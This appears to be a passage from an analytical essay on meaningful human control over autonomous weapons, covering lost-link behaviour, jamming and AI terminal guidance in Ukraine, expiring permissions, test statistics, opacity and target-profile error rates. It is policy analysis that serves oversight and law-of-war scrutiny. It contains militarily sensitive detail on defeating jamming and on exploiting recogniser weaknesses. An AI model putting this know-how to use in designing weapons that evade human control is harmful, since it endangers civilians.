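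Meeting the timing condition shows that an operator could stop a mistaken attack, but not how often she would. Suppose the link is available 60 per cent of the time and the operator, when she has a link, catches 70 per cent of mistaken attacks in time. If the two are independent, she stops 42 per cent of them (0.6 × 0.7). Out of 100 mistaken attacks, 40 go ahead because there is no link and another 18 because she does not catch them in time.

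Better training alone cannot solve this, because even a perfect operator would stop only 60 per cent of errors over that link. With a perfect link, the original operator would still stop only 70 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the link failed only when the operator would have caught the error, she would stop 30 per cent of errors. If it failed first when she would have missed the error anyway, she would stop 60 per cent. A result closer to the lower figure seems more realistic in war, because armies put jammers around the things they most want to protect, which is where attacks take place. Towns also block signals, and civilians live there.

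For the same reason, a link's availability over a whole flight can mislead. A munition might have a good connection for most of an hour over open country and lose it near the target. If the link were available in only 30 per cent of abort windows, the operator would stop 21 per cent of errors, even if the link worked for 60 per cent of the flight. Testers should therefore measure availability during abort windows.

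If the weapon instead needs approval for each attack, the same link and operator prevent 82 per cent of mistaken attacks. With the original figures, the weapon gets no answer in 40 of the 100 cases and doesn't attack, the operator refuses another 42, and 18 go ahead. But the weapon also abandons 40 per cent of its correct attacks, which a commander may not be willing to accept.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

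Lost-link behaviour is what the weapon is set to do when the communication link fails. There are four basic choices.

| Lost-link behaviour | Effect on safety | Effect on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack and wait for the link | Nothing is struck without a human check, but an armed weapon stays in the air and must eventually come down | The target may escape, and an enemy can protect it simply by jamming |
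| Return to a set place | The weapon leaves the target area, but carries explosives back towards its own side | The force can reuse the weapon, if it has enough fuel and can still navigate |
| Self-destruct | The search ends and no live munition remains, but debris or the blast may hit people below | Every long interruption costs a weapon, and the enemy may cause one on purpose |
| Continue | Nobody can correct a mistake or respond to a change | Jamming the link no longer protects the target |

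A weapon that continues after losing its link may complete an attack on a tank that the operator has already selected. The operator can then no longer cancel the attack, but a human made the decision to carry it out. The weapon may instead keep looking for targets that nobody has seen, now without the human supervision it had before the link was lost.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive replaced in 2023, set a rule for weapons on unmanned platforms that were meant to attack only targets chosen by an operator. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A design that broke this rule needed approval from senior officials.

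The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) no longer contains that sentence. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops would still generally need senior approval, because it has an autonomous mode, unless it fell under an exception such as local defence against incoming missiles. But engineers can no longer find in the text exactly what the weapon must not do when the link fails, so it is left to reviewers to ask about it.

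The 2023 directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It says designers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and explicitly states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A military planner could use this to defend a weapon that continues operating after losing its link, provided the risk to civilians in that mode is low enough.

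Designers must also decide how long the signal can be absent before the weapon treats the link as lost. If a weapon self-destructs after 2 seconds without a signal, a hill that briefly blocks the signal can trigger it. If it waits 10 minutes, it may be unsupervised for that whole time. A staged response avoids some of these problems. The weapon could stop attacking at once, circle for a few minutes in case the signal returns, then fly back or, if it cannot navigate, disarm itself.

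Even with a staged response to a lost link, jamming protects the target. This is the main military argument for letting the weapon continue its attack without the link.

### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, jamming has pushed armies strongly in this direction. A small attack drone that must be steered by its pilot until impact fails if a jammer cuts the signal a few hundred metres short of the target. An army can replace the radio link with something harder to jam, or build a drone that needs no link during the final approach.

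An optical fibre can replace the radio link. By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine were flying drones that unreel a hair-thin glass fibre behind them, which carries video and commands as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, and terrain doesn't block its signal. Of all the ways to counter jamming, this one preserves the most human control, because the pilot can see and steer until the last moment. But the spool is heavy, and the fibre's length limits the drone's range. The fibre can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a lost-link behaviour.

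Automated terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack alone. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks an object in the video. Software then tracks the object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a June 2026 article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, described drones that people still flew by hand until neural networks steered the last stretch. By August, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete an attack after Russian jamming had cut off the operator, according to *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on an analyst from a drone regiment.

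If a person has chosen the target, terminal guidance takes away less control than it may seem to. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds. An operator who needed 24 seconds to receive a warning, assess it and abort could not have stopped the attack in that time even over a perfect link, just as nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it.

Unlike a shell, the drone can change targets if its software loses the object. Smoke may hide the marked truck, and the software may pick up a similar truck beside it when the smoke clears. The pilot might notice the switch if the link were working, but the drone is flying alone because the link has gone. Designers could have the drone break off the attack when the software's confidence that it is following the same object falls too low. That would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong vehicle, but it would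 also let the enemy protect a vehicle with a smoke grenade.

Armies also try to deceive the software with dummy targets. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", October 2026) discusses what dummies can achieve now that electronic warfare may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones. Jamming alerts the operator that something has gone wrong, but if a drone that has lost its link mistakes a dummy, or a civilian vehicle of the right shape, for a target, nobody finds out until after the strike.

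Long-range drones have become less dependent on a link to the operator. In September, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Russia's newer drones and cruise weapons navigate by themselves, so Ukraine has to jam satellite navigation instead of an operator's link. Russia was expected to fit drones with 20-element antennas that resist this jamming. In October, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that Geran drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, can compare the ground below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals.

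Drones that only navigate by themselves still attack targets that people have chosen. The change is more serious when a drone that has lost its guidance searches for another target.

Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov described such a case after an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), he said two electronic warfare systems protected the capital. One kept Shaheds from finding targets by GPS, and the other disrupted those that pilots controlled by radio. The drones were therefore striking essentially anywhere, guided by their own onboard systems. Twenty-nine jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs that day, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy.

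Beskrestnov also said that a Shahed that loses its link normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but he thought the Russians had used a different setting that day. The normal setting is very dangerous over a city because the user has almost no control over what the drone hits after it loses remote guidance, and only its fuel limits the search.

This account comes from an official on one side of the war, who inferred how the drones were choosing targets partly from where they struck. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* repeats the same statement, so it isn't independent confirmation. The pattern of damage could also have come from deliberate attacks on the city centre, or from drones that jamming had thrown off course. Wreckage and flight data would be better evidence than a map of the impacts.

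If Beskrestnov is right, jamming removed what remained of human control over the attack without stopping it. The defenders still had good reason to jam, since Ukraine makes its own jamming equipment but relies on imported missiles to shoot Shaheds down. An attacker who sends a drone to a city it knows is full of jammers can foresee that the link will fail. The people who chose the drone's lost-link behaviour, and those who launched it knowing what it would do, therefore made the important decisions.

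Despite the pressure towards autonomy, Valle notes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable from a military point of view. A pilot can pass over a burnt-out tank and choose the working one behind it. It is therefore in the interest of an army with few drones to keep a person in charge of that choice for as long as the link lasts.

### Whether control before launch is enough

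If links are so fragile, it may be better not to rely on them. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. They found that American policy concentrated on indirect control, through design, testing and training. The policy used direct control when a weapon could not complete an attack as its users intended, requiring the weapon to stop or ask for further instructions.

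The American government has defended this approach by arguing that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises hardly any judgement, whereas a machine can carry out a judgement that a person made earlier. Türkiye took a similar view in September 2026 in the expert group where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to a UN transcript, it stated for the record that the group's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

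A link also has practical drawbacks. Its transmissions can reveal the position of the weapon and its operator. An enemy who breaks into it might redirect the weapon, a risk that a sealed munition does not carry. A link can also make a commander think less carefully about where the weapon might go. A commander who counts on a veto may launch with less information than one who knows the munition can't be recalled, and may find out too late that the veto doesn't work.

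The first argument for a link is the duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the strike would be unlawful. Defenders of launch-and-leave weapons can argue that a user who receives no information doesn't breach this duty, because nothing becomes apparent to her. Under that reading, commanders would benefit from choosing not to know. But under the other duties of precaution, a commander would have to explain why she used a munition that she couldn't call back if a linked one was available and would have worked.

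This matters more when the situation has longer to change before the strike. If civilian vehicles enter a target area independently of one another, on average once every 20 minutes, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/20). That chance is about 2.5 per cent for a shell that flies for 30 seconds, 14 per cent for a drone that loses its link 3 minutes before impact, and 95 per cent for a munition that searches for an hour.

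These figures are illustrative, and a vehicle in the area is not necessarily within reach of the blast. Still, the figures show why both sides are partly right. Judgement at launch is nearly enough for the shell, but it is almost useless for the munition that searches for an hour, unless limits on its search area keep it away from civilians.

A change in American policy has made reliable links more important. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive, compared it with the 2023 version. Under the 2012 version, supervised weapons could defend a base without special approval only if they were located with people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops this requirement and allows a network to connect the weapon with the people it defends.

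The change makes sense for a missile battery that stands some distance from the base it protects. But if the radio fails, an operator several kilometres away cannot cut the weapon's power, as someone beside it could. A Department of Defense directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, so a weapon that operators can stop only by radio would probably not meet the definition unless it could also stop itself.

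### Permission that runs out

The most dependable remedy is to make the permission to attack expire. In timed deactivation, the user sets a period before launch, and the weapon stops attacking when the period ends. This needs only a clock, so it works without a link. A limit on area is less dependable, because the weapon must determine its own position to stay within the area. Jamming satellite navigation can therefore defeat both a geographic limit and an order to return home. The image-based navigation that makes Gerans harder to stop would also help a better-designed weapon stay within its boundaries.

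Under required reconfirmation, the weapon prompts the operator at intervals to renew its permission to attack, and stops attacking if it gets no answer. The Department of Defense directive has a version of this. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its users intended must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum, so a user could intend a very long mission.

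Reconfirmation works well over a patchy link. Suppose that permission lasts 10 minutes and the weapon makes five attempts to renew it in that time. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so a hill would seldom cause the weapon to lose permission. But if the attempts all succeed or fail together, depending on whether a jammer is blocking the link, the chance of losing permission stays at 40 per cent. Spreading the attempts over time and place helps to distinguish patchy reception from jamming.

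The interval limits how old the last human judgement can be. On the road in the earlier example, a 10-minute interval would leave up to a 39 per cent chance that a vehicle had arrived since the operator last looked, compared with 95 per cent for an unsupervised hour. Shorter intervals reduce that chance but interrupt the operator more often, and a person who must renew permission every minute may start to do so without looking. A renewal is also worth little unless the weapon sends a current picture with the request, because without one the operator can confirm only that the communication link still works.

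If a drone has to cross a jammed area to reach its target, designers could require the operator to confirm the target just before the drone enters the area and loses its link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would cover the final 5 kilometres in 3 minutes, and it would have permission to attack only that target and only during that time. This would give the attacker much of the benefit of autonomy without letting the drone search for other targets.

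When permission ends, the weapon may still be carrying explosives. A self-destruct mechanism blows it up. Self-neutralisation makes it unable to function, for instance by disabling the fuse, and self-deactivation does so by letting an essential part, such as the battery, run out. Self-destruction leaves nothing for a child to find or an enemy to copy, but it is dangerous above a crowded street. The other two methods avoid the explosion, but the weapon may still fall on someone, and whoever finds it cannot tell that it is safe.

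These mechanisms can also fail. If a timer works 95 per cent of the time, 1 in 20 munitions that reach the end of their mission will remain dangerous. A second, equally reliable mechanism that fails independently would cut that to 1 in 400. The two should not share a battery or a circuit board, because a single fault could then disable both.

A timer cannot replace every function of a communication link, because it will end a munition's hour-long search on time but won't stop it from hitting an ambulance in the twentieth minute. The wording of rules can hide this difference. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), asks states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. The "or" means that a munition nobody can contact could meet the measure with a timer alone. If the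 text said only "and", the munition would also need a way for someone to stop it early, and an army would have to show that this still worked under enemy jamming.

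## Predictability and the operator's knowledge of the system

Even with a perfect communication link, an operator can stop only the attacks she recognises as mistakes. If she doesn't know that the search munition over the farmland confuses armoured ambulances with troop carriers, she may watch clear video of an ambulance without looking for a red cross, and let the attack go ahead. Article 36 argues that understanding a system sufficiently is one crucial way to keep meaningful human control, because without that understanding people can't predict what the system will do.

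### Reliability, predictability and explainability

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Explainability is whether people can understand, usually afterwards, why the system produced a result. Holland Michel's UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) likewise separates two demands on military AI, that it should do what people expect and that they should be able to understand why it does so.

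A munition that attacks every armoured ambulance it meets is predictable, because anyone who knows about the fault can keep it away from hospitals. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 500 encounters, in no known pattern, may be more reliable overall but is harder to plan around. If it hits an ambulance and investigators use its recovered images to trace the mistake to the shape of the hull, their explanation may help protect other ambulances, but it comes too late to prevent that attack.

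A failure rate also means little without a definition of failure. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), an article on the ethics of working with AI, describes a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never takes account of civilians nearby. The system is excellent if judged only by hits. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used a broader standard. It defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damaged people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. By that standard, a strike that hits the intended tank can still count as a failure if it causes unacceptable harm to civilians nearby, and trials on an empty range won't reveal such failures.

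The ICRC distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing how the system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, can make the process unpredictable too.

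Holland Michel gave the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its users cannot say in advance how it will move, however reliable the drone is, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replied that the same is true of soldiers sent on such a mission. In his view, people should ask whether they can predict what the machine will do in each situation it might meet.

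That is a fairer demand on engineers, but the commander needs to know both how the munition responds to an ambulance and whether it is likely to meet one. Testing can help only with the munition's response.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose developers run *n* independent trials and the munition never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

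(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. It is good when there are more than about 30 trials.

By this standard, 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. A munition that fails once in 200 encounters would have about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300. The true rate may be much lower than 1 per cent, but showing that would take more trials. Developers would need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

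If the munition failed once in the 300 trials, the bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent. The developers would probably fix the fault, but the repaired software would be a new version, so strictly they would have to start counting trials again.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause the effect. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

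Both questions apply to weapons. If the tests included no ambulances, a clean record provides no evidence about ambulances. If 30 of the 300 trials involved ambulances, the bound for ambulances alone is about 10 per cent. The trials also have to be independent, because 300 approaches to the same tank on the same sunny afternoon may provide little more evidence than one.

Simulations make more trials affordable, but they include only what programmers thought to put in. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on developmental testing, which engineers use while they build a system. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers live-fire testing and operational testing, which examines how a system performs in realistic use. Armed forces need both developmental and operational testing because, as CNAS (2025)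 cautioned, technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

### Changed surroundings

Engineers face a similar problem with driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that treating a car's failure rate as constant assumes that the car is in its final version and that its operating conditions don't change. Weapons are seldom in a final version or used in unchanging conditions.

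Suppose the munition wrongly attacks 0.2 per cent of the ordinary vehicles it meets and 8 per cent of the armoured ambulances. If only 3 of its 300 test encounters are with ambulances, it has about a 43 per cent chance of making no wrongful attacks in the tests. Near a field hospital, where half the vehicles are ambulances, the same munition would wrongly attack 4.1 per cent of the vehicles it meets, about four times the bound from the tests.

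New conditions can also make the munition respond differently to a familiar object. Snow may cover a marking, or a crew may weld a metal cage to a truck that alters its outline. In a summary of its research on data problems in autonomous systems, UNIDIR calls such failures "known unknowns", because they are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate" (UNIDIR, 2021). More testing would find some of them, but not all.

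### Deception by an enemy

The 3/*n* calculation treats failures as chance events, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then creates them. A weakness that appeared in 1 of 10,000 random trials could appear in almost every attack, and every munition with the same software would share it. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but a clean result shows only that those people found no weakness in the time they had.

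The ICRC's position paper adds hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) shows how deception can undermine even a correct judgement. A tank crew is about to fire at a military building when a usually reliable data feed warns of civilians in front of it. An enemy has secretly taken over the feed to stop the attack, but by coincidence there are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, and they have good grounds to trust the feed, but it would have shown civilians even if no one had been there. A test that scored only whether the answer was right would count this as a success.

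### Learning after deployment

Some machine-learning systems could keep changing during a mission, so that the software used in an attack would no longer be the version that was tested. The ICRC objects that such a weapon may apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee. It also thinks the weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Wood is much more willing to accept opaque weapons, but also warns that learning during a mission can cause deeper unpredictability.

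Developers more commonly retrain the software between missions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that when retraining takes only weeks or months, developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it. If testers can run 100 trials a day, they need a month to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, so they would never finish testing a version if a new one replaced it every three weeks.

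Earlier trials may still provide some evidence about a system that has since changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests treating the failure rates before and after a change as two separate but related unknowns. The more reason there is to expect the rates to be similar, the more the old record counts. A constant rate may also be a fair approximation if simpler safety systems, which do not learn, prevent most of the failures. In a weapon, a fixed rule that blocks every attack outside a set area could prevent some mistakes, whatever the retrained software identifies as a target, but it would not protect an ambulance inside the area.

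Swarms, which are groups of weapons that coordinate with one another, are also hard to test, because the group may behave in ways that no single weapon does. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probabilities alone.

### What the operator and the commander need to know

Devitt quotes a view, recorded by the CCW expert group in 2018, that an operator must know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the surroundings, and have enough reliable information to make conscious and lawful decisions.

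For the farmland munition, the operator would need to know before activation what triggers an attack and which harmless objects resemble the target. She should also know what the munition does when she aborts an attack or loses the link, and which signs suggest that it is operating in conditions it wasn't tested in. A drop in the confidence score on her screen is a poor sign by itself, because the software can give a high score to a wrong identification.

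The commander needs more detail about how closely the tests match the mission, and less about the screen. This includes whether the trials covered ambulances, dust and the software version in use. The commander also needs to know what else is in the area that day and what could enter it before the search ends. The ICRC expects commanders to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. A commander with no recent report on the hospital road cannot account for those changes, however precisely they know the munition's failure rate.

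Few commanders can read raw test data before a mission, so they need the findings in another form, probably most usefully as stated operating limits. If testers find that a munition confuses ambulances with troop carriers, the army can forbid its use within a certain distance of medical sites. A commander can follow that rule without knowing any statistics. But if she isn't told the reason for it, she may not realise that it should also cover a road that ambulances use.

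Limits can also depend on the state of the weapon. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own visual classification, a human operator and confirmation from other intelligence sources. If the drone loses communications and has only its camera and software, there may no longer be sufficient grounds for an attack, and it may have to withdraw. Trials with all the sources working would not show how well the drone performs with only one of them.

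William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a state has to decide whether a weapon is legally acceptable before issuing it. Commanders may then assume that it is, subject to any limits in the weapon review and the document that sets out its intended use. If the intended circumstances of use change, the state needs further legal advice.

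This division of labour is sensible, because no commander can repeat a year of testing. But if the testers miss a problem, everyone who relies on their tests will miss it too. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, and to check whether the system reliably alerts the operator when it is not working as designed. The alert is a good requirement, but the complete list seems unattainable if, as UNIDIR argues, some failures are impossible to anticipate.

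Training gives operators practical knowledge that they cannot get from a list of the system's limits. They should see the munition fail as well as succeed, in surroundings like those of the mission, so that they learn what an error looks like on the screen. Training on a similar weapon may mislead them, because systems that look alike can make different mistakes. Operators may need to train again after a major software update.

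Some knowledge of a system will come only from using it. The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a fact sheet from the Pentagon's AI office, accepts that testing all operating conditions is impossible and calls for testing to continue after fielding. But a munition usually destroys its records when it explodes. Unless it transmits its last images before impact, or someone inspects the site, its mistakes may never enter the statistics.

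### The dispute over opaque systems

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if its users lack the expertise to understand it, or if it has too many connections for anyone to examine. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for instance because it rewrites its own program during operation and leaves no reliable record of the code that ran.

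The ICRC considers using a weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch also considers explainability essential to meaningful control.

Boothby asks whether good test results could be enough without an explanation, given that a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons. Suppose every tank in the trials stood on churned mud and every ambulance on tarmac. The munition might have learned to recognise the mud rather than the tanks. It could then pass thousands of trials and still attack an ambulance that drove onto mud. More trials of the same kind would not expose the flaw, because they would all pair tanks with mud and ambulances with tarmac.

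Wood thinks critics overrate explanations. Many autonomous weapons already in use contain no AI, and a soldier can use them responsibly by knowing when they work. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. A full list, written in advance, of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a shorter one would be inaccurate.

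Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an image-recognition system that produced heat maps showing which parts of a dog photograph it had relied on. The map explaining why the animal might be a Siberian husky looked much like the map explaining why it might be a transverse flute. An operator who saw only the husky map would have found it convincing. Wood fears that explanations may lead armies to think anyone can operate these weapons without much training, which would add to over-trust.

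Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults. An operator with good operating limits doesn't need to know how the munition distinguishes a tank from an ambulance. But someone had to decide how far those limits could extend beyond the conditions of the trials. If the engineers don't know whether the munition recognises a tank by its hull or by mud, they have little basis for saying that it will work in another season. Wood's argument is therefore persuasive about the operator, but it doesn't show that a state can approve a weapon its own engineers can't explain, except for conditions very close to those of the tests.

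Wood proposes that operators rely on familiarity with a system instead of explanations of its behavior. He compares opaque weapons to military dogs, whose handlers can usually predict what they will do without access to their minds. A handler may predict a particular dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist could. Wood would have armies assign dedicated handlers to individual AI systems, or to small groups of linked ones, and ideally train handlers and systems together.

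The comparison with dogs suits a reusable drone better than a munition that explodes on its first mission. A handler can learn how a type of munition behaves through simulation, but can't get to know an individual munition the way a dog handler knows a dog. Unlike dogs, autonomous weapons can also change suddenly with a software update, and many can develop the same fault at once. Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point.

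People are opaque and make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfect soldier. Boothby answers that people can identify and understand a human error and learn from it, but may not find out what went wrong with an AI in time, or at all. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets a threshold of 1 failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure. Each version would need that many trials in each kind of environment where the failure rate might differ.

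Wood and Rebera take a middle position. They argue that opaque systems should not be deployed by default, and that a commander who lacks a minimal understanding of a system's functions and likely mistakes should not use it. They make an exception when so many threats are arriving at once that a commander expects to lose the capacity for sound judgement. Even then, she should first look for simpler systems or delegate to other people. If neither is enough, she may hand some tasks to the opaque system, within limits that reflect how little she knows about it.

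This relies heavily on a commander's assessment of herself while she is under great pressure. Wood and Rebera add that someone who has delegated correctly should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise she delegated too much. She would then have almost none left to deal with an unexpected alarm at midnight. They also concede that opacity can make it impossible to set suitable limits, because users may not know what mistakes could occur.

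One of their examples, in which the commander delegates only the interception of incoming missiles and drones, is easier to defend. Over open sea, such a system encounters fewer kinds of object than a munition searching farmland does, so testers can try it against much more of what it will face in use.

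## Restrictions on targets, area, duration and number of attacks

A missile-defence system over open sea is easier to predict partly because few kinds of object come near it. A commander on land can create similar conditions by limiting what a weapon may attack, where it may search, for how long, and how many times it may strike. She sets these limits before launch, so they work even when nobody approves each strike. The limits give her control by ruling out most of the strikes she would otherwise have to judge in advance.

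The farmland munition already has all four limits. It attacks armoured vehicles, within 40 square kilometres, for one hour, and it can strike only once. Even so, its commander cannot be sure that it will not hit an ambulance. How much protection each limit adds depends on quantities that an armed force can estimate. The figures below are illustrative.

### How a target profile matches the wrong object

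An object is a military objective because of what it contributes to the fighting and what an attacker would gain by destroying it. Sensors cannot measure either of these, so designers substitute properties that sensors can measure, such as the shape and heat of a hull.

The ICRC describes four conditions for striking the right object. Everything that fits the target profile must be a military objective, the sensor must read its surroundings accurately, the software and fuse must respond correctly, and the munition must hit what it has selected. Better engineering can improve the last three, but a munition that recognises armoured hulls perfectly will still attack armoured ambulances if its profile is "armoured hull".

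Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) notes that limiting the types of target can reduce the range of unintended objects that match the target profile, such as civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. If designers required tracks and a turret as well as armour, the profile would exclude most ambulances, but also the wheeled troop carriers that the commander wants to destroy. A profile based on the emissions of a military radar excludes nearly all civilian vehicles, but the enemy can defeat it by switching the radar off. An army that keeps missing targets therefore has a reason to loosen its profiles.

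A commander can also limit the attack to targets that people have already found. On 4 September 2026, while explaining the CCW expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon, the group's chair distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a category within which the weapon chooses its own targets. According to a United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation.

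"The five tanks by the eastern wood" is thus a much stricter limit than "armoured vehicles", because someone has looked at those tanks. But the munition may use the same profile for both, and it cannot distinguish these five tanks from any others. Only a small search area and a short search time limit it to those five. If the tanks drive away and an ambulance arrives, the munition will treat the ambulance as one of the five.

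The law requires commanders to consider what besides the intended target could trigger a weapon. In the ICRC's view, launching a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or if those launching it do not know what else could trigger it.

### Why a 99 per cent recogniser can be wrong half the time

Suppose a munition's software detects 99 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other objects. The share of the objects it flags that are real targets depends on the base rate, the proportion of all objects in the area that are real targets.

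A manufacturer could truthfully call software 99 per cent accurate if it correctly classifies 99 per cent of targets and 99 per cent of other objects. In a place where 1 per cent of 10,000 objects are targets, this software detects 99 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 other objects, so only half of its 198 matches are correct. In a place where 20 per cent of 10,000 objects are targets, it detects 1,980 of the 2,000 targets and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 other objects, so about 96 per cent of its matches are correct.

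In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-match rate and *b* the base rate,

share of matches that are correct = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When targets are rare, reducing false matches raises the share of correct matches far more than detecting the last few targets does. With a base rate of 1 per cent, cutting the false-match rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises that share from 50 to 91 per cent. Even if the stricter setting missed a fifth of the targets, 89 per cent of matches would be correct.

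The base rate can also fall during an operation. Suppose the army in the first example sends many munitions and destroys 90 of the 100 targets. If the wrecks no longer match the profile, the software will detect about 10 remaining targets but still flag 99 other objects, so only about 9 per cent of its matches will be correct. An operation that began with acceptable odds can therefore become much more dangerous to civilians as targets are destroyed. An enemy can produce the same effect by withdrawing its tanks. Planners should estimate the base rate for the end of the search as well as the beginning.

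These percentages show how far to trust a match, but not how many mistakes a mission will produce, which depends on how many civilian objects the weapon encounters. A commander can reduce that number by limiting the area.

### Limits on area

If a munition examines every object in its search area once,

expected false matches = density of civilian objects × area × false-match rate.

If there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software falsely matches 1 per cent of them to a target, a search of 40 square kilometres produces an expected 0.5 × 40 × 0.01 = 0.2 false matches. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. Limiting the search to 4 square kilometres lowers the expected number to 0.02 and the chance to about 2 per cent, so the commander can cut the risk by roughly nine-tenths with the same software.

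A commander can reduce the area on the day of the attack. To reduce the false-match rate as much, engineers would need a better recogniser and thousands of trials to confirm the improvement.

A smaller area also improves the base rate if the commander draws it around known targets. Suppose the 40 square kilometres contain 20 civilian vehicles and 5 tanks, and all the tanks are in a 4-square-kilometre corner with 2 of the civilian vehicles. Targets make up 20 per cent of the vehicles in the whole area but about 71 per cent of those in the corner. If the munition searches only the corner, more than 99 per cent of its expected matches are correct. If the commander doesn't know where in the area the tanks are, a search of a tenth of it has only about a one-in-ten chance of covering any given tank. Armies with poor intelligence therefore lose the most from a limit on area, and they also know the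 least about the civilians there.

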